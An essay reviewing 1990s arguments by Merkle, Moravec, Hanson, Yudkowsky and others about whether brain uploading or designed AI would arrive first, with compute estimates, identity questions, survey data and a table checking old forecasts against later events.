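The last row comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. He analysed memory experiments and found that people retained about two bits per second, whether they studied words, pictures or music. He did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle considered 10¹⁸ bits a safe allowance for an upload.

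A molecular scan would supply much of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss, and researchers would not have to choose in advance which molecules to stain. They would still need much of the missing theory about which molecules matter, because reducing a synapse to 100 bits requires knowing which of its features affect behaviour.

The information in the brain must also survive until the scan. Merkle proposed that a person is truly dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are so damaged that no future technology could work out what they had been. He called this information-theoretic death. He argued that long-term memories involve physical changes at synapses, large enough that freezing probably would not erase them. He was more cautious about how long the information lasts without blood flow, writing that the evidence "supports but does not prove" that it survives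 for at least a few hours.

### Would the upload be the same person?

For people who planned to be uploaded themselves, the choice of method could determine whether they survived. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 28 July 1999, den Otter called the scan version of uploading "utterly useless from the individual's point of view". He thought a program made from a scan might remember his life but would be someone else. He said he opposed this kind of uploading as much as he opposed conscious AI.

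He wrote that he had been a very different person at the age of two but still considered himself the same individual. He would accept a dramatic transformation as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control throughout, which gradual replacement could allow but a destructive scan could not.

This left den Otter, who wanted to be among the first uploads, dependent on the more difficult technology. When he rejected scanning, Yudkowsky replied, "So. No backups." Yudkowsky had argued that a "rough, destructive, but adequate scan" would probably come before a perfect, harmless one. He also believed that nobody could make a faithful upload without help from an already superhuman mind, and he called the first volunteers suicide volunteers.

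Moravec had no such objection to copies. He held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He imagined people storing themselves on tape. If an accident destroyed a person, loading the tape into a blank computer could bring the same person back, without any memories formed since the recording.

Merkle saw little reason to say that the real person had gone if uploading changed their behaviour less than a beer or a night's sleep does. He imagined asking the upload, which cheerfully confirms that it is the same man. That answer could not have settled anything for den Otter, because any accurate copy would give it, even one running while the original was still alive and objecting. Merkle advised people who thought their identity depended on their particular atoms to "think carefully before eating their next meal", since eating also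 replaces atoms. For them, he noted that his repair machines could keep the original molecules in a "filing cabinet" and put them back.

Besides destructive and gradual uploading, Chalmers considers nondestructive uploading, which leaves the original brain intact, and uses it to raise a doubt about destructive uploading. Suppose technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. We would naturally say that the original man is still Dave and the program is a copy. But if the program isn't Dave while the man is alive, it is hard to see why killing the man would make it Dave.

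One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him. The program would then be Dave only if the man were gone, which makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Another answer is that psychological continuity is enough, so the program may have a claim to be Dave whether or not the man were gone. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive, but says he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading.

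Gradual replacement avoids the break that worried den Otter, but it only postpones the problem of copies, because once the patient is a program, anyone with access to the computer can run a second copy.

### How much computing power would an upload need?

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the best-understood large piece of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each carries roughly ten results per second, such as the detection of an edge or movement. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce a comparable result. Matching the retina would therefore take about a billion instructions per second.

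The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec chose a ratio of 10,000 as a compromise, which gave him an estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second for the whole brain. In his 1998 article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he again used the retina as a "rough conversion factor".

Merkle tried a different method, based on energy. A brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed that about 10 of these go into useful computation. In many nerve fibres, an impulse jumps between gaps in a fatty sheath that are about a millimetre apart. The membrane along that millimetre stores electrical charge like a capacitor, and the impulse discharges it. With a capacitance C of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage V of 0.11 volts, the energy is:

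½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules

Ten watts is ten joules per second, enough to power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ of these jumps every second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle started from the time a person takes to recognise a picture, about a tenth of a second. In that time a signal travels about 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, or about one synapse per jump.

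Merkle thought this estimate was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. But in the *Extropy* essay he calculated the energy from the number of sodium ions that flow through the membrane instead, and got only 3 × 10¹² jumps per second, more than 600 times fewer. The earlier figure is probably closer, because the later calculation has more than 300 million ions crossing the membrane along a millimetre of fibre, when about 600,000 are enough to change the voltage. Merkle concluded that the true number lay towards the low end of a range from 10¹² to 10¹⁶, then used 10¹⁶ to be safe. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, used 10¹⁵ instructions per second.

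In modern graphics processors, at 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the estimates come to:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Graphics processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹³ | a tenth of one |
| Hanson | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Merkle, from energy | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 20 |
| Merkle, upper limit | 10¹⁶ | 100 |

A well-funded laboratory could reach even the highest figure, and the largest supercomputers have exceeded 10¹⁸ operations per second since 2022. In 1989 Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach his figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, personal computers in 1999 were still a million times too weak and would need two or three more decades of progress to close the gap, which they have now done on Moravec's scale.

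Moravec's scale suits designed AI better than uploads, though. He counted the instructions that an efficient program needs to do the retina's job, and somebody must understand that job to write the program. Uploading was attractive because it wouldn't require that understanding. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec acknowledged that his number allows only a few hundred thousand calculations per second for every few hundred neurons, and that modelling each neuron separately might take far more. Merkle's count of nerve impulses is closer to what an upload would have to reproduce, but a computer may need many instructions to simulate one event at a synapse. If it needs a thousand, Merkle's upper limit rises to 10¹⁹ and the largest supercomputers fall short again.

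Memory is a tighter limit. A graphics processor for AI typically has one or two hundred gigabytes of fast memory, or about 10¹² bits, so holding Merkle's 10¹⁸ bits would take about a million such processors.

### Where molecular nanotechnology stands

Nanotechnology has advanced much less than computing. Clark and Leitl debated a scenario in which it arrived in 2015, a date Clark thought a little early. Nobody has yet built an assembler or a machine that can enter a brain and take over a neuron's function.

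The best evidence Merkle could offer in 1994 was an experiment at IBM, in which Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange single xenon atoms on a nickel surface four degrees above absolute zero. Researchers have since become much better at this. Merkle predicted that engineers would store one bit in one atom between 2010 and 2020, and in 2017 a team at IBM did so with atoms of holmium. But they too worked close to absolute zero, with a microscope vastly larger than the atoms it moved. Chemists have also made molecules that rotate or travel along a track, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for such work. These molecules cannot follow a program to build other objects, which Drexler's assembler was meant to do.

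Medical machines are further behind. In 1990 Japan's trade ministry was planning to spend about $170 million over ten years on robots less than a millimetre long that would travel through veins and repair organs. Even those would have been thousands of times longer than the arm of the assembler Merkle had in mind. Today's brain implants are fixed electrodes. Neuralink's device, first implanted in a patient in January 2024, has 1,024 of them. They pick up signals from nearby neurons but cannot replace any, and the smallest number of machines Leitl thought gradual replacement would need is about a thousand times larger.

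Merkle's timetable for repairing frozen patients was longer. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), he expected the necessary medicine in the late 21st or 22nd century, which is still decades away.

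## Why did Robin Hanson think uploads could come before designed AI?

Merkle and Moravec had argued that uploading was possible. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson asked what would happen if it arrived before anyone had managed to design a human-level AI. Most of the essay is about the consequences, especially how cheap copying would push down wages, but it opens with his reasons for thinking uploads could come first. He didn't number his premises, but there are five:

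1. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, and designing an intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt.
2. If so, engineers may have computers as powerful as a brain well before they know how to program them with human-level intelligence.
3. The brain consists of small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each has a limited number of internal states and limited ways of affecting the others, so researchers can model it while still ignorant of how the brain works as a whole.
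4. Technicians will learn to take a brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections.
5. A model built from good enough units will behave like the original brain, though it may not reproduce every detail.

Hanson expected software to lag behind hardware. He pointed out that programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was new, and he expected that people would likewise not know at first how to get the most out of computers that matched the brain. He even thought existing hardware might be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer. He was right about the lag, since by 2008 the largest supercomputers were fast enough to match the brain by his own figure of 10¹⁵ instructions per second, but nobody then knew how to give them human-level intelligence.

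Physics made Hanson confident that the brain's units could be modelled. Ordinary physical and chemical processes are local and finite, and a brain's stable states survive small disturbances. He concluded that a workable model of each unit must exist, "though it may be hard to find". He considered Penrose's suggestion that quantum gravity plays an important part in the brain extremely unlikely.

He offered much less support for the claim that AI is hard. In a footnote, he called it his impression from nine years of AI research and admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls that he was a physics student in 1983 when he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He worked at Lockheed and then at NASA, and came away believing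 that impressive demonstrations reveal little about how much work remains.

In the essay, Hanson worked out what would follow if uploads came first. He called the scenario "rather likely", but he chose it partly because he could analyse it, while most of the future was unclear to him. In a 2008 online debate, which appears in a collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he called uploading "the AI scenario I understand best". An economist can say a lot about minds that have human motives and work for wages, but very little about a machine nobody has designed. That is a good reason to study uploads, but it doesn't make them more likely to come first.

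The five premises do not establish that uploads would come first either. Hanson did not estimate how long it would take to model the units well, and slow progress in understanding the brain could delay uploads as well as AI. His argument depends on the units being much easier to understand than the whole brain.

### Can engineers port a mind?

Hanson compared uploading to porting an old program to a new computer, which programmers can do without knowing what each part is for. Designing AI is more like rewriting the program from scratch. But he added that whoever ports a program must understand the language it was written in.

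In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed three requirements for an upload: fast parallel computers, scans with fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its own state. When the science journalist Horgan asked in *When Simulations Replace Reality* how engineers could emulate something scientists could not explain, Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree. Engineers would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organisation.

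The fly brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 partly supports Hanson's view, because most of its predictions about feeding and grooming were right even though they built it without a theory of either behavior.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on knowing the language. The writer Timothy Lee objected that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them. The designers' specification lists which details of the machine matter, so a programmer can ignore the rest. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so modellers would have to guess which details to keep. Lee expected small errors to grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

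An essay in The New Atlantis illustrates the problem with a simple computer that could store its symbols either magnetically or as colours painted on paper tape. Both versions have magnetic properties and colours, so an observer has to know the builder's scheme to tell which of them matter to the computation.

Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution had done much of the designers' work. Unlike the weather, a device that processes signals has to keep them separate from everything else going on inside it, or it could not do its job. Brains keep working after a blow to the head, or under moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. So Hanson thought that only a tiny fraction of a brain's physical details should matter. He also pointed out that 200,000 people already had artificial ears, none of which simulate the physics of a real ear. And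 he wanted only a machine that could replace human workers in most jobs, so the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be enough.

In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee answered that nobody had made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, so they built a new device to do the same job or, in Hanson's terms, rewrote the ear. Lee is right about this. Artificial ears show that people can manage with an imperfect replacement, but not that engineers can copy a part whose function they do not understand.

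Lee's other example, protein folding, has held up poorly. He argued that knowing all the parts of a system and their rules does not guarantee that anyone can compute what the whole will do. Biologists knew the chemistry of proteins well, but he doubted that computers would predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted many such shapes with high accuracy. However, AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes researchers had already measured, and did not calculate each shape from the physics of the parts, so it does not show that Hanson's method works.

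Hanson's point about drugs is also weaker than it looks. A drug disturbs a brain for a few hours and leaves most of its wiring in place, whereas a modelling error could permanently affect every cell of one type. Hanson expected such trouble in 1994, writing that most early models would fail on details like the hormonal regulation of emotions, and would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

These faults would be harder to fix than those in a badly ported program, because a destructive scan leaves no working original to compare with the copy.

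### Would brain research produce AI first?

Even if Hanson was right that researchers can model the parts of a brain separately, AI builders could use those models too, without waiting for a complete set. An upload needs a scan of the whole brain and a good model of every type of cell, because anything missing might change the person or stop the model from working. AI builders have no particular person to reproduce, so they could take whatever brain mechanisms researchers had already worked out, such as the way a circuit learns from experience, and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering.

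The result would be neuromorphic AI, which Eth defines as AI based loosely on the principles of the human brain, rather than an emulation of a particular brain. In 2014 Bostrom expected researchers to be able to make a crude upload, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before they could make one that kept someone's beliefs and personality. He thought their work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier.

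Yudkowsky had come to the same view. He reported that everyone at workshops following a Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, wished uploads could come first, but that they could not see how to get there without somebody building neuromorphic AI on the way. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares the question to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machines would have flapping wings like a bird's, which the Wright brothers' aircraft did not.

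After his 2016 book on uploads, Hanson responded to people who thought AI would follow uploads almost immediately because researchers could examine uploads and experiment on them. He doubted that this would speed up AI research by anything like a factor of two. He compared studying brains to learning to program by inspecting other people's tangled code after a computer has translated it into machine instructions. The code works, but it is very hard to see why. If he was right, the partial models available before the first upload should help even less.

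This reply works if a brain's abilities depend on a great many special-purpose circuits, each of which researchers would have to decipher. It is much weaker if most of the brain's complexity comes from learning, because an AI builder who discovered the brain's learning method could then train a new system from scratch without deciphering the finished circuits. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* disputes the view, which it associates with Hanson, that uploading does not require understanding how the brain works. Its writer had previously argued that building brain-inspired AI is "infinitely easier" than understanding the brain.

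Engineers have since trained capable large language models without being able to explain in detail how the models work. This undermines Hanson's contrast between rewriting and porting, since he expected only porting to avoid the need for understanding. But the engineers did not get their method from detailed models of brain cells, so their success does not confirm the route Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

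### Hanson's survey of AI researchers

In 1994 Hanson had only his own impression of how fast AI was moving, but he later tried to measure it. *AI Progress Estimate* describes his return in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI, his old speciality. He guessed that in twenty years his field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, without speeding up. A few others there who had worked in the field for as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question.

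| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language | 20% | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not given |
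| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data | 5% | Faster for 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster for 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster for 5 years |
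| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

Peter Norvig, then at Google, gave no percentage. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, and that search engines had become far better than people at recalling facts.

The forecast follows from simple division. If a field covers 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years. At 5%, it takes 400. Hanson at first concluded more loosely that AI probably had at least a century to go, and perhaps a great many. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level, and that building an AI with broad abilities would probably take longer.

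The answers are a weak basis for such a calculation. Faltings and Kautz both said computers had reached human level twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, as in drawing up a timetable. Rossi thought the related field of constraint reasoning had come only 10% of the way. They may have had different tasks in mind or different ideas of human level, and in either case an average of their answers does not measure any one thing.

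The division also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but the last three people to comment on the pace, Kelley, Kautz and Legault, all reported it. They commented during the rise of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Hanson did not allow for this in his forecast.

Hanson sensibly asked experts about each field as people had defined it twenty years before. Otherwise they might have counted only the areas that had turned out well. But asking this way makes it easy to picture each field advancing slowly by its own methods, when a single general method could advance many of them at once.

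The blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over surveys with better methods in favour of an informal one that suited his views. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that nobody should believe AI researchers who say human-level AI is fifty years away, because their dates change with the wording of the question. He preferred to ask researchers how far their field had already come, because they could answer from what they had seen for themselves.

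Hanson's result depended heavily on whom he asked. A larger, more systematic survey in 2016 also asked about past progress, and its respondents reported acceleration more often than his did. Extrapolating from their answers gives 36 years to human-level AI, compared with 372 years from Hanson's sample.

AI researchers were also divided over uploads. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of respondents at conferences on human-level AI included whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors did.

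### What Hanson has said since large language models

In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson compared three ways of reaching human-level machines. Programmers could keep improving software at the past rate, which would take two to four centuries. They could discover a grand theory that made everything easier, which he doubted would happen. Or they could port the brain, which he thought plausible within roughly a century. His 1994 essay had not compared dates in this way. He later said that his view did not depend on uploads arriving within a century. Even if they took many centuries, he expected them to come before AI made by the usual methods, which he described as hand-coded algorithms, including statistics.

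In the 2019 interview, Hanson said the AI boom at the time looked no different from earlier ones. He argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, and that people without a good idea of how much work remains have no reason to think they are five years from the end rather than halfway there.

After GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E appeared, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and said he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". He still favoured uploads, but by much less, judging them only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. His date covered both routes, so he also seems to have become less optimistic about uploads than he was in the talk.

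His later comments are in the same range. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting AI to transform the economy in the next few centuries, perhaps as brain emulations and "perhaps also in more alien forms". The notes to *From Poetry to Programming*, an interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, list human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years among its topics. As of 2024, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still expected uploads before other cheap forms of human-level AI.

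Hanson prefers to judge AI by what people pay for it. He wrote that workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI, whose share had been tiny for decades and was rising very slowly. He bet that GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. By about September 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning.

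## Why did others expect designed or evolved AI before uploads?

Hanson thought engineers would find it easier to copy a mind than to design one. Moravec, Leitl and Yudkowsky thought the opposite, though they disagreed about how machines would reach human ability. Moravec expected it to come from better and better robots, Leitl from programs evolved on molecular computers, and Yudkowsky from a program that would take over its own improvement.

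### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec began with AI's embarrassing early trouble with simple physical tasks. By the 1960s, programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. But when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely where a six-month-old child would not have.

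His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and are extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it so badly that a machine can match them quite easily. On this account, seeing and moving, which people share with other animals, would be harder to build into a machine than abstract reasoning.

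Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, considered three routes to intelligent machines. The first was to imitate nervous systems directly. He called this "very slow", partly because examining a working brain is so tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change that. The second was conventional AI, which had captured some aspects of rational thought, but he reckoned that this was only about a millionth of the problem. He put most of his hope in the third, robotics, where engineers would add abilities to machines a few at a time, in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. They could take hints from real nervous systems, which he compared to peeking at the answers in the back of a textbook, but they would not need to copy an entire nervous system.

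He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The figures below come from Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

| Dates | Millions of instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary buildings |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
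| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

If a first-generation robot could not finish a job in someone's kitchen because the work surface was too small, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or find different software. A second-generation robot would make several false starts and then probably find its own solution, because separate programs would make it more likely to repeat whatever had worked. Its owner might train it by saying "good!" and "bad!". A third-generation robot would practise the job in simulation first, and could learn a new one by watching somebody do it. If someone told a fourth-generation robot that the water was running in the bathtub, it would add the water to its simulation, see that the tub would overflow, and go to turn off the tap.

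The dates come from hardware. Moravec observed that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or about thirtyfold per decade, and each generation in the table has about thirty times the power of the last. (The 1993 version gives only 3,000,000 for the fourth generation. That breaks the pattern and falls below the 10,000,000 that he thought a human brain needed, so it was probably a slip.)

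A schedule like this shows when robots could have enough computing power, but not when anyone will know how to use it. Moravec expected the software to keep up for commercial reasons. The robots of the early 1990s cost as much as houses and were about as intelligent as insects, but the few used in factories were already encouraging more research, and he expected each later generation to have more customers. Uploading offers much less income during development, because few people would pay for a partial upload, while a robot with the mind of a reptile can be sold to sweep floors.

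Moravec still believed that people could eventually become machines. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he wrote that it would probably be possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain while preserving the person. But he was discussing life around 2050, by which time he expected robots to have matched human beings.

Computer hardware has advanced faster than Moravec predicted, but robots have advanced more slowly. A modern graphics processor performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than three times the power he assigned to robots of the 2030s. He expected that by about 2010 there would be a household robot that could cook, clean and weed the garden by loading a new program, but such a machine is still not an ordinary product. The first robots to sell to households in large numbers were vacuum cleaners in the early 2000s, which could do only one job. Driverless taxis now carry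 passengers in several cities, and companies are testing humanoid robots in factories.

He put reasoning last, but it came well before reliable robot hands. This is less surprising than it looks from the table, because he expected conventional AI researchers to keep improving reasoning programs while the robots developed. But he thought machines would understand language properly only with help from a robot's model of the physical world. He conceded that a purely verbal program could predict the overflowing bathtub if it had been given the fact that baths overflow, but thought a simulator would save people from writing down endless facts like this. Language models have since learned many such facts from text that people had written for other reasons.

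His observation about reasoning and movement has held up better than his timetable. In the 1990s he pointed out that computers could play chess at grandmaster level but no robot could handle the pieces as well as an average person. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with a DeepMind employee placing its stones on the board.

### Breeding minds on nanocomputers

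Leitl and John Clark both assumed that nanotechnology would arrive, but they disagreed about what people would do with it. Clark expected uploading to follow quickly because, with assemblers, almost anything people could imagine would be either "dirt cheap or impossible". Computers had already fallen in price, from machines that only large government agencies could afford to birthday presents for children.

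Leitl answered that a supercomputer might use the same processors as a home computer, but few schoolchildren owned a machine with 6,000 of them. His more important objection was that nanotechnology would help AI more than it would help uploading. He thought nearly optimal molecular computers would be very easy to build, and that breeding a superhuman AI from scratch on them would be much easier than scanning a brain. Selection would favour programs that ran well on molecular hardware, while an upload would have to make the same hardware behave like nerve cells.

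Leitl gave no figures, but an invented example shows why he needed such fast computers. Suppose a breeder tests 1,000 programs in each generation, each program needs a year of experience before it can be judged, and success takes 10,000 generations. Even with a separate computer for every program, the work would take 10,000 years at the speed of a human brain. On computers that ran a million times faster, it would take less than four days. That speed would also answer Merkle's worry that people might need a thousand years to rediscover what evolution had found.

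The weakness is that nobody knows how many generations or programs would be enough. Bostrom estimated in 2014 that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to replay the evolution of nervous systems in a year. The largest supercomputers perform a little over 10¹⁸. A breeder could take shortcuts by selecting for intelligence directly, since natural selection acted mostly on other traits, such as resistance to disease, but it is hard to say how much computation this would save.

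A breeder also needs a test that only an intelligent program can pass. In the early 1990s the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed. Some grew tall and fell over, which made them move fast for a moment without walking. A test of general intelligence would leave far more room for solutions like that, and the breeder might not notice them, because a program can pass without anyone understanding how it works.

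Leitl's comparison is untested. It depends on molecular computers, which nobody has built, and he did not claim that breeding would be easy without them.

### Yudkowsky's calendar

Yudkowsky gave what he called CRNS dates for almost everything. CRNS stands for "Current Rate No Singularity", as Yudkowsky (2000) explains in *The Plan to Singularity*. A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody made a special effort, and none of the other technologies on the list arrived first. His date for uploading therefore assumes no nanotechnology to help with the scan, and his date for AI assumes no molecular computers to run it on.

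These were his main estimates:

- Molecular nanotechnology: 2015, a date he took from a 1995 magazine interview with Drexler. He later moved it to 2010 or earlier because of new results and investment.
- Adults with brains altered to make them more rational: 2015
- AI: 2020
- Headbands that connect a mind to a computer: 2020
- People whose brains doctors had altered in childhood, and who were now old enough to contribute: 2030
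- Uploading: 2040
- Uploading for everybody: 2060

He called the numbers "best guesses", and for nanotechnology he also gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He meant the numbers mainly to show which technologies had a chance of arriving before a deadline if people worked harder on them, rather than to predict what would happen.

In a message that den Otter answered on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky's deadline was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman, though it might happen in 2006. The five-year gap between 2015 and 2020 seemed small enough to close, unlike the twenty-five-year gap between 2015 and uploading in 2040. He told den Otter that no amount of optimism or plotting would change the order.

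Yudkowsky also thought AI projects were easier to run in secret. In the summer of 1999 den Otter suggested that opponents of technology might discover AI research and seriously damage it. Yudkowsky replied on 1 August that they would damage uploading more, because it is much harder to run an uploading project using PGP, a program for encrypting email. Four days later he explained that programmers could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers with secure connections. To amplify someone's intelligence by surgery, a team would need a hospital, brain scanners and a laboratory that could adapt equipment developed for treating epilepsy. Uploading would need either nanotechnology or a huge laboratory, and he wrote that "you can't hide the lab".

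This shows that more people could attempt AI and would be harder to stop, but not that any of them would succeed. Yudkowsky did not claim to be certain. "I'm not saying it's easy," he wrote. "I'm saying it's easier than uploading."

He soon gave up part of the argument. By the time he published his plan on 1 January 2000, he had dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, because it would attract protests and regulation. He expected to rent a supercomputer instead. Today's leading AI companies train their largest models in data centres that are at least as hard to hide as a brain-scanning laboratory.

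A better argument in the plan was that investors could easily fund AI. Yudkowsky wanted to start an industry around a modest product, an AI that would help programmers find mistakes and write software more cheaply. The profits would attract other companies and pay for better AI. Moravec had hoped for the same thing from robots. Roughly this happened with software, as companies could sell language models, including programming assistants, while the models still made many mistakes.

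### Where did 2040 come from?

Den Otter thought a twenty-five-year gap between nanotechnology and uploading made no sense, because Yudkowsky had also written that people would develop almost everything Drexler had described within a year of building the first assembler. In his message of 5 August, den Otter bet that if assemblers arrived in 2015 and were as powerful as Yudkowsky believed, full uploading could be feasible in 2020, about the same time as AI. Uploading for everybody in 2060 would come forty-five years after the assembler, and he asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting an "anti-singularity".

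Den Otter had also checked the source of Yudkowsky's date. Yudkowsky had said it came from Merkle's report on mapping the brain, from which he remembered the phrase "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". Den Otter could not find those words in the report, which did not assume nanotechnology and whose forecast ran only to 2009.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, "You're right. Interesting." He still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 for uploading without nanotechnology, but could not say where he had seen it. He also did not think Merkle's wiring diagram would preserve a mind or even its basic ability to compute.

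So the correction did not show that uploads would come sooner. Merkle's date was earlier than 2040, but it was for a smaller achievement. Yudkowsky's date now had no source, but he used it again in his plan. In March he had given the same year for a different event, the first human to become superhuman with the help of extremely advanced nanotechnology. The date was probably a hunch, since he kept it while his reasons for it changed.

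To deal with the twenty-five-year gap, Yudkowsky introduced another unit, NRNS, which counts the time from the arrival of nanotechnology. He didn't spell out the initials, but by analogy with CRNS they probably stand for something like "nanotechnology rate, no Singularity". His estimates were:

| Time after nanotechnology arrives | What people could build |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons |
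| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Defences against runaway assemblers, but not against deliberate weapons |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploads |
| 6 years | Supermarket kiosks that upload people without harming them |

If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, Yudkowsky's estimate would put uploading in 2019, a year earlier than both den Otter's guess and Yudkowsky's own date for AI. Yudkowsky had fully conceded den Otter's point about how quickly uploading would follow assemblers.

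One of his two reasons for still expecting AI first was the timing in the top row of the table. If self-copying weapons came after three months and uploads after four years, a war might kill the people working on uploads, or everyone. Den Otter thought people would probably have escaped into space by then, but Yudkowsky expected the United States government to seize the technology and could not see how space colonies would come about.

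The other reason was that molecular computers would also speed up AI, which his date of 2020 did not take into account. In his plan, Yudkowsky suggested designing a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, so that programmers could start it as soon as molecular computers existed. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching an enormous number of possibilities. He expected molecular computers to be one of the first uses of nanotechnology, so a superhuman AI might appear almost immediately.

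Yudkowsky's evidence was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed it had examined two billion moves per second against Kasparov's two. The real figure was about 200 million positions per second, but the machine did win by searching. Unlike a program's redesign of itself, though, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether brute force could produce human intelligence.

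Den Otter proposed making uploads safe by testing the process on increasingly complex animals. He argued that if researchers could upload a dog, a dolphin and a monkey, they could probably upload a person. Yudkowsky called this a big "if". Den Otter wanted his own consciousness to continue in the machine. An experimenter can check that an uploaded monkey still climbs and eats, but not whether the original monkey's consciousness has continued.

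### The forecasts and the record

By December 2026 most of the dates had passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | A map of a whole human brain | By 2009 | Researchers had imaged less than a millionth of one |
| Moravec, 1994 | Mass-produced general-purpose robots | 2000–2010 | Mostly single-purpose machines |
| Moravec, 1994 | Robots that learn on the job | 2010–2020 | Successes in laboratories, few products |
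| Moravec, 1994 | Robots that rehearse in simulation | 2020–2030 | Developers often train robots in simulation |
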